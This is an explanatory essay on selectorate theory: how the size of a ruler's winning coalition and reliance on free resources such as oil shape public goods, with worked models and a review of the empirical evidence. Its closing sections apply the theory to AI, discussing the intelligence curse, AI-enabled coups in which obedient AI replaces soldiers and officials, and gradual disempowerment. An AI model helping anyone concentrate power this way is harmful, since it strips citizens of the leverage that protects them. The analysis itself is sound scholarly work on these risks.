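# Selectorate theory and rulers who no longer need workers

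## How the number of supporters a ruler needs shapes what citizens receive

Selectorate theory, from political science, holds that whether a government provides for most of its people or enriches a few insiders depends on how many supporters its leader needs to stay in power. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith retold it for general readers in *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011). The two also extended it to governments funded by free resources, which are revenues such as oil rents or foreign aid that take little work from citizens. Writers on AI have since used this reasoning, or something close to it, to argue that rulers who can automate most work will lose their reason to look after most people.

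### Whose support counts

The theory divides a country into four groups, each inside the one before. N is everyone who lives there. The selectorate, S, is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader and a chance of joining the leader's supporters. The winning coalition, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must have to stay in power. The fourth group is the leader.

The selectorate (S) and the winning coalition (W) can vary greatly in size. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of England in 1199, when the selectorate consisted only of the 197 barons and the pope who chose Richard I's successor. In the Soviet Union, nearly every citizen had a tiny chance of rising to prominence, so the selectorate was close to the entire electorate. Saddam Hussein's Iraq also had universal suffrage, but Hussein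 needed the support of only the Republican Guard and his own kinsmen. Bill Clinton's winning coalition in 1992, by contrast, was about 43 percent of the electorate.

In selectorate theory, leaders want first to gain and keep power, and then to have as much government money as possible left to spend as they choose. Bueno de Mesquita said at Growth Lab's *#DevTalks* (2022), a Harvard seminar series, that a leader might spend this surplus on civic-minded projects or put it in a Swiss bank account. To keep the coalition loyal, leaders hand out private goods, which only its members receive (money, contracts, posts, permission to be corrupt), and public goods, which everyone in the country receives (security, clean water, civil liberties).

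W is the number of people whose support the leader needs, and those people may include none of the workers the leader depends on. Leopold II of Belgium personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908 and grew rich on ivory and rubber gathered by enslaved Congolese. He needed their work but not their consent, because an armed force of under 20,000 men with 400 European officers held down a country of tens of millions. As many as 10 million people may have died, and Leopold built roads only where they helped move rubber to market. In Belgium, where he depended on an elected government, he backed public works, wider suffrage and laws to protect women and children. Belgium and the Congo differed in much besides the size of W, so the case proves little about causes, but it shows that a coalition can exclude an entire workforce the leader cannot do without.

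Citizens' work also matters to a ruler, separately from the size of the coalition, because it produces tax revenue. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2008) assumes that healthy, informed and mobile citizens produce more, and that the government taxes what they produce. Even a ruler with a tiny coalition therefore has some reason to provide public goods. *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory* (Gallagher and Hanson 2013) points out that in the original 2003 model, people outside the selectorate can put pressure on a ruler only by working less when the tax rate climbs too high, which reduces revenue.

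### Dividing a fixed budget

The effect of coalition size is easiest to see when the government's revenue is fixed at R, so that productivity plays no part. A unit of public goods costs p and reaches everyone. A unit of private goods costs 1 and reaches only one person, so giving one to each of the coalition's W members costs W. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith model a member's satisfaction from g units of public goods and z units of private goods as √g + √z, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before.

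The best package for the coalition maximizes √g + √z subject to pg + Wz = R. At the best split, the last bit of money must buy the same satisfaction whichever way the leader spends it:

1/(2p√g) = 1/(2W√z), and so √g/√z = W/p.

The ratio of spending on public goods (pg) to spending on private goods (Wz) is then W/p, so the public share of the budget is W/(W + p).

In an example with invented numbers, the budget R is 1,000 and each unit of public goods costs p = 100. A coalition of 10 does best when about 9 percent of the budget goes to public goods, which leaves 91 units of private goods for each member. A coalition of 900 does best when 90 percent goes to public goods, which leaves each member 0.11 units of private goods. People outside the coalition receive only the public goods, which amount to 0.9 units in the first country and 9 in the second. This difference doesn't depend on the leader's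 character. It arises because private goods must be divided among the coalition's members, so they become a less effective way to win support as the coalition grows.

The price of public goods, p, matters as well as the size of the coalition. If p fell from 100 to 10, even the coalition of 10 would want half of the budget spent on public goods.

### Why supporters stay for less

That calculation gives the most a rival could offer by spending all the available money. A sitting leader can usually pay much less because supporters fear losing their place under a successor. The theory calls the hold this gives the leader over them the loyalty norm.

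A challenger needs defectors to take power and will promise them a great deal. Once in office, though, the new leader finds out whom he likes and trusts and rebuilds the coalition around those people. *Political Life Cycles*, a January 2026 article by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, gives the example of Fidel Castro, who appointed 21 ministers on taking power in 1959. Two were out by the end of that year, and Castro replaced four more in 1960. A would-be defector already has a place under the current leader and can't know in advance whether the challenger will keep him. In the 2008 model, every member of the selectorate is equally likely to end up in the lasting coalition, so the defector's chance of a place is W/S.

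Write ĝ and ẑ for the challenger's best offer, and δ for the discount factor, the weight people put on next period's rewards relative to this period's. With square-root utilities, the supporter stays if

√g + √z + (δ/(1 − δ)) × (1 − W/S) × √z ≥ √ĝ + √ẑ.

The third term on the left is the value of a secure place, which grows as W/S shrinks. If δ is 0.5 and both sides offer the same public goods, the condition reduces to z/ẑ ≥ 1/(2 − W/S)². A supporter then needs about 25 percent of the private goods that the challenger promises in order to stay when W/S is 0.01, and about 44 percent when W/S is 0.5.

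The two mechanisms reinforce each other. The table extends the earlier example to a sitting leader who pays just enough to keep the coalition's support and divides the spending in the proportions worked out above. The smaller coalition comes from a selectorate of 1,000 and the larger from one of 1,800.

| | Coalition of 10 | Coalition of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Defector's chance of a lasting place (W/S) | 1% | 50% |
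| Leader's total spending, out of 1,000 | 277 | 907 |
| Left over for the leader | 723 | 93 |
| Private goods per coalition member | 25 | 0.10 |
| Public goods for every resident | 0.25 | 8.2 |

Residents of the second country get more than thirty times the public goods. About a tenfold difference comes from how the leader divides the money, and the rest comes from the weaker loyalty norm, which forces the leader to spend most of the revenue instead of keeping it.

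A leader who could choose would therefore have a small coalition and a large selectorate. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think this is the purpose of rigged elections with universal suffrage, because no insider feels safe when everybody is a possible replacement. People outside the coalition want it to be large, because otherwise little of the money reaches them.

### How far the data support it

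Testing these claims requires a measure of W, the number of people whose support a ruler needs, but nobody has counted them directly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead approximate W using Polity, a data set that scores the political institutions of almost every state since 1800. A country gets one point if its regime is not military, one if its chief executive did not inherit office or win it in a rigged and unopposed election, one if recruitment to that office is open to more than hereditary heirs, and one if stable political groups regularly compete for national influence. The total is divided by four, giving an index with five possible values from 0 to 1. The measure of S has only three values and depends on how a country selects its legislature.

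The authors called these measures "crude and primitive", and the scores support that description. India, Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore and the Soviet Union of 1990 all score 0.75.

Early results using this index looked strong, especially on political survival. Among leaders with small coalitions, those who presided over thriving black markets (used as a sign of private goods) had a 10 percent chance of lasting at least 19 years, while those who delivered peace and fast growth had the same chance of lasting at least 13.5 years. With large coalitions the order reversed, at 8 years for leaders with thriving black markets and 12.5 for those who delivered peace and growth. The 2003 book added dozens of regressions in which a larger W was associated with longer lives, more literacy, cleaner water and freer citizens.

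However, W correlates with Polity's democracy score at about 0.8, so W might simply be measuring democracy. The four authors tried to rule this out by controlling for democracy. Their control was the residual from regressing democracy on W and S, which is the part of democracy that W and S leave unexplained. This residual is uncorrelated with W by construction, so the estimate for W still includes the effect of everything that W and democracy share. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) proved that the estimate therefore has exactly the same omitted-variable bias as it would with no control for democracy.

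When the actual democracy scores replaced the residuals, much of the evidence disappeared. Of the 70 coefficients the book reported for coalition size, 28 lost statistical significance and another 5 became significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70 cases. The book credited the largest coalitions with nearly 13.5 extra years of life expectancy, more than four times the corrected estimate. On government spending, where the theory makes one of its plainest predictions, the coefficient on coalition size (W) went from +2.32 to −4.47. Clarke and Stone left open the possibility that the theory is right and the problem lies in the data.

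Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and their two colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal with *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the criticism of the method and ran new tests that did not use it, controlling for the elements of democracy other than coalition size (W). Coalition size now had the predicted sign and was statistically significant for 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did.

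The error is beyond dispute, and the core correlation seems to have survived its removal. But no regression could fix the index used to measure W. At the extremes of democracy and autocracy, W and the democracy score are practically the same variable, with a correlation of 0.9995. The correlation drops only among the regimes in between, to 0.63. Any evidence that W matters apart from democracy therefore has to come from those regimes, where a five-step scale is least informative.

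Gallagher and Hanson remained sceptical for this reason, and they had a more basic objection to how the theory treats dictatorships. China, Vietnam and North Korea have identical scores for W and S for nearly the whole period of the data, yet China and Vietnam grew fast and cut poverty sharply while North Korea stayed poor. Judging by W, the Philippines should have outgrown Taiwan and South Korea between 1950 and 1970, but it did not. Gallagher and Hanson attributed these differences to who was in the coalition and what they wanted, which the theory leaves out by assuming that all members of the selectorate have the same preferences. A narrow alliance of officials and industrialists may want schools, ports and a healthy workforce for its own purposes.

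Gallagher and Hanson also describe a case that fits the theory badly for a different reason. Between 1997 and 2001, Chinese state-owned enterprises laid off more than 30 million workers, who had no say in choosing the country's leaders. The government arrested labour organizers, but it also paid back wages and overdue pensions and expanded unemployment insurance and a minimum-income guarantee. Gallagher and Hanson interpret this as a response to the threat of unrest, which the 2003 model does not include.

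In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015), Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson went further and questioned whether S and W mean much in autocracies that have no working rules of succession. If no institution settles who chooses the next leader, observers have no basis for measuring either number. China specialists, for instance, have disagreed over whether party elders and the military belong in the Chinese selectorate. This matters for testing the theory, because an observer who identifies the members of W by who receives rewards has made it true by definition that leaders reward W.

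In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) replaced the old index with a measure built from V-Dem, a large project that rates political institutions with the help of expert surveys. They compared the new measure with eight standard indicators of regime type across 30 measures of government policy. The new measure generally predicted policy better, including among non-democracies, where critics had most reason to doubt it.

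Melnick and colleagues then applied the new measure to 165 countries between 1970 and 2019. They compared each country with itself over time, which removes fixed differences in culture or geography. An increase in W from 0.4 to 0.8, roughly from the 25th to the 70th percentile, was associated with a rise of about 0.4 standard deviations in public goods and 1.2 standard deviations in freedom of assembly.

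The larger of these two figures is weaker evidence than the figure for public goods, because a country where many people have a say in choosing the leader is almost bound to let them assemble. The public goods figure also has a weakness, which the authors acknowledge. Their indicator rates how equally political groups can access public services, so a country could score well by giving everyone very little.

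The prediction about economic growth has held up less well than the others. In 2001 Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reported that income per head grew by 3.04 percent a year under the most democratic leaders and 1.78 percent under the most autocratic. By the time of the Growth Lab talk, Bueno de Mesquita's own regressions showed no significant effect of coalition size on the growth rate, but they did show an effect on its variance. Small-coalition countries swing between booms and disasters, especially when leaders change, while large-coalition countries grow at a modest, steady rate.

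## What rulers do when revenue does not depend on citizens' work

In the examples so far, the ruler had a fixed budget, and people outside the coalition could only receive whatever public goods the ruler provided. In the 2008 model by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, those people have influence because they produce most of the government's revenue and can revolt. A ruler who fears a revolt can offer more public goods or take some away. Which option works better for the ruler depends partly on where the government's money comes from.

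### When a revolt threatens

Revenue in the model is

R + N × r × f(g).

Government revenue consists of R, the income from free resources, plus tax. Each of the N residents produces f(g) and pays a share r of it in tax. Output rises with public goods, g, but each extra unit raises it by less than the one before. A ruler who taxes work therefore gets back part of what public goods cost, while R stays the same however the ruler treats citizens.

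Some public goods, which political scientists call coordination goods, also help people organize against the ruler. A free press and freedom of assembly, for example, let citizens find out what the government is doing and meet others who object to it. The model has only one kind of public good, g, so it assumes that ρ(g), the probability that a revolt succeeds, rises with g.

A revolutionary promises citizens a democracy in which the winning coalition is half the population. Joining the revolt costs each rebel k, whether or not it succeeds. If G(g) is what a citizen would gain from a successful revolt, compared with living on under the present ruler, citizens stay at home as long as

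ρ(g) × G(g) ≤ k.

Providing more public goods raises the chance that a revolt succeeds (ρ), because people can organize, but lowers what people would gain from it (G), because they already have more. Revolt is therefore a threat mainly at intermediate levels of public goods, since it would probably fail at low levels and people are fairly content at high levels.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith illustrate this with an invented country of 10,000 people, all of them in the selectorate. If the coalition has fewer than 39 members, the ruler supplies fewer than 233 units of public goods, and citizens want a revolution but can't organize one. If it has more than 662 members, the ruler supplies more than 465 units, and citizens could organize a revolution but don't want one.

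Between those sizes, the package that suits the coalition would provoke a revolt, which the ruler can avoid in two ways. The ruler can contract public goods to 233 units, where a revolt has about a 35 percent chance of success, or expand them to 465, where a revolt would almost certainly succeed but would gain people little. The ruler contracts if the coalition has up to 494 members and expands if it is larger. The exact thresholds depend on the invented parameters.

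### What a cut in public goods costs

The effect of taxation on this choice can be calculated from the paper's equations. A ruler with a coalition of 200 would supply about 343 units of public goods if no revolt threatened. Cutting this to 233 saves 22,000 but loses 16,300 in taxes, because people produce less. Raising it to 465 costs an extra 24,400 but brings in 15,200 more tax. A ruler who taxed nobody would save the full 22,000 from the cut and pay the full 24,400 for the increase.

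Coalition members also lose public goods in a contraction, and the ruler must make up the loss with private goods to keep them loyal. This becomes expensive when there are many members, so rulers with larger coalitions expand public goods instead. For a ruler with a small coalition, contraction also strengthens the loyalty norm, because private goods make up more of what supporters receive.

Free resources supply only about 1 percent of revenue in this example, yet the ruler still contracts over most of the range in which revolt threatens. Contraction doesn't require oil or aid, then. To see what free resources change, one can solve the same equations again with every unit of revenue coming from them and the total held constant:

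| Coalition size | Public goods when taxes supply about 99% of revenue | Public goods when free resources supply all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 194 | 4 |
| 900 | 500 | 260 |
| 5,000 | 611 | 577 |

With a coalition of 10, public goods almost disappear when revenue no longer comes from taxes. Under taxation, each of the first 156 units brings in more tax than it costs, so even a ruler with no interest in citizens' welfare would supply them. The ruler with a coalition of 900 faces no threat of revolt under taxation, but does once the revenue is free, and contracts in response. With a coalition of 5,000, little changes, because so large a coalition wants public goods for its own members.

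The coalition of 900 faces a threat of revolt because free resources also give citizens more reason to rebel. Citizens get little of the oil money under a small coalition, but a democracy would spend much of it on public goods, so they have more to gain from a revolution. A ruler who relies on contraction therefore has to cut public goods further to make revolution hopeless.

In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's simulations, more free resources typically widened both the range of coalition sizes at which revolt threatens and the range at which rulers contract. They could not prove this in general, and their own example is a partial exception. In that example, raising free resources (R) from 1,000 to 10,000 at the same tax rate slightly lowers the coalition size at which the ruler switches from contraction to expansion, from 494 to about 465. The extra money lets challengers offer the coalition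 more, and a contracting ruler must match those offers largely with private goods. The model's prediction is therefore clearer when free resources replace taxes than when they add to them.

### How each answer changes the coalition

Either response to the threat tends to change the size of the coalition later. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2010) describe a small-coalition ruler who expands public goods as caught between insiders who want private goods and citizens who want public ones. Enlarging the coalition removes this conflict, because a larger coalition also prefers public goods. The expansion is also hard to reverse, since a free press granted to calm one protest makes the next one easier to organize.

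Once rewards consist mostly of private goods, each remaining member of the winning coalition (W) gains more when fewer people share them, so W tends to shrink. The theory therefore predicts that free resources will lead threatened small-coalition rulers to restrict coordination goods first and then rely on fewer supporters.

All this assumes that a ruler can't stop people organizing without also making them less productive, but a government can build ports and technical schools while censoring newspapers. According to a Hoover Institution article on strategic coordination, some autocrats have weakened the link between economic development and democracy. Growth normally brings the communications and education that an opposition needs, but these rulers have achieved growth without giving opponents those tools. The better a ruler can do this, the less taxation protects citizens' freedoms.

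### Tests on oil and foreign aid

To test the model, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith examined how changes in countries over five years depended on their oil exports, foreign aid and coalition size. They measured coordination goods with an index that combines a civil liberties rating, radios per head, the number of general strikes and whether the government reported its tax revenue. They separated cases in which the threat of revolt was rising from those in which it was falling by comparing the number of demonstrations, riots, general strikes, attempted assassinations and revolutions with the number five years earlier.

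The data on coordination goods cover 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. Where the threat was rising, oil or aid worth 10 percent of GDP was associated with a drop in coordination goods of about a fifth of a standard deviation in the smallest-coalition systems. It had no significant effect in large-coalition systems, as the theory predicts.

The data on coalition size (W) cover 134 countries between 1962 and 1999. Under a rising threat, oil exports worth 10 percent of GDP were associated with a fall in W of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a small change, equivalent to one country in twelve dropping a single 0.25 step on the index. Aid had no significant effect on W in the smallest-coalition systems when W was measured with this index, but it did when Polity's democracy score was used instead. Where the coalition was already fairly large, aid under a rising threat was associated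 with a larger W.

The paper calls its measure of threat "primitive". One difficulty is that general strikes count as evidence of a revolutionary threat in this measure and also as evidence of freedom of assembly in the index of coordination goods. The results were similar, however, when civil liberties alone replaced that index.

A bigger problem is that oil seems to matter whether or not the threat is rising. The theory predicted that free resources would leave coordination goods unchanged without a credible threat. But in the smallest-coalition systems, each percentage point of GDP from oil was associated with a 0.010 drop in the index when the threat was rising and a 0.014 drop when it was falling. Both estimates are statistically significant. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith stress that oil and aid together had no significant effect when the threat was falling, but this is mainly because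 the estimate for aid was imprecise.

One explanation is that rulers act before unrest becomes visible, in which case a count of riots and strikes would miss many important threats. Another is that oil leads rulers to cut public goods even without any threat of revolt. The ruler with a coalition of 10 in the table above does this because public goods no longer pay for themselves through taxes. These regressions can't distinguish between the two explanations.

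Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also mention in a note that measures of health depended much less strongly on free resources. This fits the idea that rulers target the goods that help people organize. It also means the evidence that oil leads rulers to curb freedom is stronger than the evidence that it leads them to neglect their people's health.

Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin, whose work Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite, also found that higher oil revenues, reserves and prices reduced press freedom in non-democracies but had little effect in democracies.

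### Whether free resources keep rulers in power

The 2010 article examines whether free resources help leaders survive. For leaders with small coalitions, non-tax revenue worth 10 percent of GDP roughly halved the risk of removal, and oil exports worth 10 percent of GDP cut it by about 20 percent. Neither had a significant effect on the risk for leaders with large coalitions.

The oil result is fairly fragile. It was significant only at the 10 percent level, and it was no longer significant once the regression included aid, which had no significant effect either. Non-tax revenue and oil exports were also almost unrelated across the data, with a correlation of 0.12, so the two results support each other less directly than they might seem to.

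Protest affected leaders' survival as the theory predicts. In most of the regressions, a rise of one standard deviation in mass protest over three years increased a small-coalition leader's risk of removal by 20 to 30 percent. It had no effect on that risk for large-coalition leaders, whose citizens can protest freely and have little reason to want a revolution.

The same article also examines the size of the coalition (W), and these results are probably the best evidence for the model. Rising protest tended to be followed by a larger W in countries without oil and a smaller W in countries with enough of it. In comparisons of each country with itself over time, the direct effect of oil disappeared, but the combination of oil and rising protest still predicted a smaller W. However, neither aid nor non-tax revenue showed the same interaction with protest, although both count as free resources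 in the theory.

The article's evidence on aid comes partly from cases described by the political scientist Nicolas van de Walle. International lenders withdrew support from Benin and Zambia during crises, and both countries democratized. France kept financing the governments of Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire, which survived their crises without reform.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also tested whether coordination goods help people protest. Rulers try to prevent any unrest they can foresee, so the two researchers used earthquakes, which no ruler can anticipate. In the smallest-coalition systems, a serious earthquake raised protest by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Moving one step up a three-step scale of press freedom, for instance from "not free" to "partly free", raised it slightly more, which gives a ruler who fears revolt good reason to control the press.

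The claim that free resources make people want to rebel has less support. In the 2010 regressions, neither oil nor non-tax revenue had a significant effect on the level of protest after controlling for protest in the previous year. The paper interprets this as a sign that rulers had already prevented the unrest.

*Curving the resource curse* (2020), a study of nonviolent resistance campaigns, found that low levels of oil and gas revenue made a campaign more likely to start, while high levels made it less likely. It suggests that oil might calm people because governments with oil money can lower taxes, spend more on welfare, and pay security forces well enough to keep them loyal. The selectorate model has no separate place for soldiers or police, so it leaves out one of the main things a ruler can buy with free resources.

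Repression seems to work better for rulers with such revenue. Girod, Stewart and Walters (2018), in *Mass protests and the resource curse*, studied rentier states, which live mainly on resource rents rather than taxes on their people's work. They found that protest movements were more likely to break up under repression when the state's resource revenues were higher. If the reverse also holds, rulers should have to become more democratic as the oil runs out. A Center for Global Development working paper reports this in its title, *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*.

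### Threats from the masses and from insiders

Most autocrats who lose power are removed by insiders rather than by citizens. *Political Succession* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2017) added coups to the model, along with shocks such as a leader's illness or an economic downturn. In this version, rulers enlarge the coalition when they mainly fear a mass revolt and purge it when they mainly fear a coup.

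Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) tested this in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*. They first estimated the risk of a revolt or coup in each country and year from recent protest, economic growth, existing institutions and the leader's age, health and time in office. Health matters because supporters of a dying leader can no longer count on future rewards. They then used their newer measure of coalition size to check, across 162 countries, whether the estimated risks predicted how W changed from the year before to two years after.

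A higher risk of revolt predicted a larger coalition, and a higher risk of a coup predicted a smaller one. In the simplest version of the analysis, a rise of 10 percentage points in the risk of revolt was associated with an increase of about 0.014 in W, the measure of coalition size. The same rise in the risk of a coup was associated with a decrease of about 0.04. When the effects could vary with coalition size, actual revolts and coups had no consistent effect on the direction of change. Middle-sized coalitions were the least stable, as the model predicts.

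The estimated risks predict revolts and coups poorly. Leaving aside fixed differences between countries, the first step explained less than a tenth of the variation in these events. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expected this, reasoning that a competent ruler deals with a visible threat before it becomes an uprising. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since poor predictions of revolts and coups then count in its favour. The factors used to estimate the risks, such as protest and economic growth, might also change institutions in ways unrelated to a ruler's fears.

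The finding that rulers usually enlarge the coalition when they fear a revolt does not necessarily conflict with the earlier results on oil, because the 2022 figures average over rulers with very different sources of revenue. The regressions do not include oil or aid, so the study can't show whether rulers with free resources respond differently.

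## How the argument is applied to AI

AI could make ordinary people less important to a ruler in two ways. It could replace workers as the source of government revenue, much as oil does, so the ruler would gain less by looking after citizens. Unlike oil, it could also replace the soldiers, police and officials whose support keeps a ruler in power, so the ruler would have to please fewer people.

### AI as a source of revenue

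In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) use the term "intelligence curse" for the loss of incentive to invest in people once AI does the work. They argue that powerful actors, meaning states, companies and bureaucracies, look after ordinary people because people bring in money through taxes or profits and can threaten an actor's hold on power by voting or revolting.

Most states tax a varied economy, so they earn more when citizens are productive. This gives them a reason to build schools and roads, run fair courts and protect the flow of information. Companies behave similarly. Silicon Valley firms, for example, offer free meals and laundry because skilled engineers can leave for a competitor. Being useful also gives people the bargaining power to sometimes win concessions that cost a state money.

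Rentier states have much less reason to do any of this. According to Drago and Laine, these states invest enough to extract the oil and get it to port, but gain nothing from better schools. Their main example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion and where an estimated 73.5 percent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The example is weak because untapped minerals bring in no revenue, and because the World Bank, in the passage they quote, blames conflict, instability and authoritarian rule.

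The next step in the argument is that AI would turn ordinary states into something like rentier states. If AI did most of the work, governments would tax the companies that make and use it instead of taxing wages. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while oil supplies about 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest watching the corporate tax share, since a tax mix closer to that of resource states would show that the resource curse was taking hold.

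Proponents of the argument also answer the objection that people will always want humans in some jobs, such as teaching. Parents may well prefer human teachers, but their preference doesn't give the state a reason to pay for schools. A state that taxed AI companies to give everyone a basic income might also fall behind rivals that did not.

Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil for several reasons. Oil runs out, so oil states have a long-term reason to develop industries that employ people, whereas AI doesn't run out and keeps improving. An oil state also needs people to staff its army and ministries, and AI and robots could eventually do that work too.

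Revolt would also offer people less protection. Drago and Laine think a state with advanced AI could spot nearly every serious threat and that cheap autonomous drones might defeat an armed uprising. They add that a regime that made concessions could always return to repression. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect such concessions to be hard to reverse, so Drago and Laine would be right on this point only if surveillance stopped a free press from helping people organize.

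Drago and Laine's list of investments that would stop paying off seems too long. It includes infrastructure and stable government, but AI companies need electricity, working courts and secure property. Drago and Laine themselves expect land, energy and data centres to keep their value. The argument is stronger for schools and clinics, which mainly benefit people.

### What the argument owes to selectorate theory

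Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* doesn't use selectorate theory directly. It mentions Bueno de Mesquita and Smith only in two passages quoted from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who study welfare in oil-rich states. One passage lists them among theorists who expect rulers of oil-rich states to neglect the population. The other cites them to support the view that welfare brings such rulers a lower economic return and political changes they don't want.

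There may also be a less formal connection. In the chapter of *The Intelligence Curse* on the social contract, Drago and Laine warn that the "keys to power" might come to run entirely through land, capital, resources and control over AI. CGP Grey, who makes educational videos, used the same phrase in a video based on *The Dictator's Handbook*. Boing Boing's *This 20-minute explainer video lays down three rules for becoming a dictator* (2016) summarizes the video, and Laughing Squid's *Three Basic Rules For Rulers* quotes its narration, in which a king's keys are the people who run his army, collect his treasure and enforce his laws. Drago and Laine give no source for the phrase, so the shared wording doesn't prove that they borrowed it.

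The keys that Drago and Laine describe are assets, which can't refuse to cooperate as the people in Grey's account can. Drago and Laine also mostly treat a state as a single actor seeking revenue and strength against its rivals, whereas selectorate theory starts from a leader who could lose office. *The Intelligence Curse* can therefore explain why a government might gain less from educating its people, but says little about whose support the leader would still need.

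### AI in place of soldiers and officials

Even Leopold II needed an armed force to hold the Congo. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very rapid AI progress could bring, considers what would happen if a ruler no longer needed such a force. It cites *The Logic of Political Survival* for the point that even dictators need a coalition, whose members can abandon or overthrow them. A dictator could manage with a much smaller coalition if obedient AI did the work of soldiers, police and officials. The regime could also maintain loyalty more easily, by keeping a copy of a loyal system and renewing its workforce from that copy.

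*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, extends the concern to democracies. Forethought argues that people who seized power with human help could later replace even their closest allies with AI. It doesn't expect AI systems to obey individual leaders by default, since there will probably be pressure to make them follow the law, especially in the military. But it worries that leaders with enough authority could overcome that pressure.

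Drago and Laine are less sure that automated armies would make coups easier. Fewer people would have to go along with an order, but software can set stricter limits than social norms can on who may give orders.

Some historical evidence supports the idea that military technology affects how many people a ruler needs. Drago and Laine take an example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 article by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could have bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Ironworking later let states arm much of the population, after which power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. If ironworking increased the number of people whose support rulers needed, autonomous weapons might reduce it again.

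*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone tries to seize power. It argues that states serve people partly because people vote, and partly because states need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. A government also can't do too much harm to the population from which it recruits its soldiers and police, who might refuse orders or let others overthrow it. Selectorate theory leaves out this restraint because it assumes that coalition members care only about what they themselves receive.

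In this account, states adopt AI to save money and keep up with other states, and gradually stop depending on their citizens. Elections might continue while voters and even politicians lose control of real decisions. The leader at the centre of selectorate theory could therefore lose power along with everyone else.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that redistribution would solve the problem. If the state paid citizens out of AI profits, citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. *Tearing at the Seams?*, a literature review on automation and democracy, concludes that the greatest threats to democracies are large-scale automation of labour and the inequality it could bring.

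### The argument in the model's terms

Both parts of the argument can be expressed in the variables of selectorate theory. The results below are inferences from a model that was not developed with AI in mind.

In the 2008 model, taxes on AI profits would raise R, the income from free resources. Each resident's output, f(g), would fall, and better public goods would no longer raise it much. This resembles the earlier calculation in which free resources replaced taxes on work. Public goods in that calculation almost disappeared with a coalition of 10 but barely fell with one of 5,000. Losing workers' taxes would therefore be disastrous for people under a narrow dictatorship but much less serious for people whose government needs broad support. The model implies neglect everywhere only if coalitions also shrink.

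Surveillance and automated policing would lower ρ, the chance that a revolt succeeds. The effect on public goods would depend on how the ruler had been responding to the threat of revolt. In the earlier example of a country funded by taxes, a ruler with a coalition of 200 cut public goods to prevent a revolt, and could safely restore them if surveillance made revolt hopeless. A ruler with a coalition of 600 had expanded public goods to keep people content, and would then supply fewer. Citizens would also lose their main way of pressing a ruler to enlarge the coalition.

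AI wealth could make people more eager to revolt, because a democracy would have more to share. If satisfaction grows with the square root of what people receive, as assumed earlier, and the ruler spends the same share of revenue as before, a hundredfold rise in revenue makes the gain from a revolution about ten times larger. The chance of success would then have to fall to a tenth of its former level to keep people from revolting.

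AI that could fill any supporter's post would also have the same effect as a very large selectorate (S). A challenger with such a system would have little reason to keep the people who defected to him, so a defector's chance of a lasting place in the coalition, W/S, would approach zero. The table compares this effect with that of a smaller coalition (W). It uses the earlier fixed budget of 1,000, none of it from citizens' work, a discount factor of 0.5, and a selectorate of 1,800 in every row but the second.

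| | Leader's total spending | Private goods per coalition member | Public goods for every resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of 900 | 907 | 0.10 | 8.2 |
| Coalition of 900, with W/S close to zero | 826 | 0.09 | 7.4 |
| Coalition of 10 | 276 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Coalition of 1 | 253 | 250 | 0.025 |
| Coalition of 10, public goods at a tenth of the price | 446 | 22 | 22 |
| Coalition of 1, public goods at a tenth of the price | 275 | 250 | 2.5 |

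In this example, the danger comes almost entirely from the ruler needing fewer supporters. Shrinking the coalition from 900 to 10 reduces residents' public goods by 97 percent, while making supporters replaceable reduces them by only about 9 percent.

Economic growth could make up for some of the loss, because all the amounts in the table rise in proportion to revenue. To restore residents' public goods to their original level, revenue would have to grow about 32-fold with a coalition of 10 and more than 300-fold with a coalition of 1. Drago and Laine accept that abundance might leave people materially well off after they had lost power, but they distrust any arrangement in which people cannot defend what they receive.

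Cheaper public goods would help more. If AI cut their price to a tenth, residents under a coalition of 10 would receive more than they originally did under a coalition of 900. Medicine or teaching could plausibly become that much cheaper. Lower prices would do little for a free press or freedom of assembly, because rulers don't restrict them to save money.

### As the coalition approaches zero

A ruler whose coalition shrinks to a single supporter still spends about a quarter of revenue, nearly all of it on that person, because a challenger could offer the same person almost the entire budget. This share depends heavily on how much supporters care about the future. With a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.5, about 1 percent of revenue would be enough.

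If the coalition disappeared, nobody could remove the ruler, and the model would no longer determine what the ruler spent. Residents would receive whatever the ruler chose to give them.

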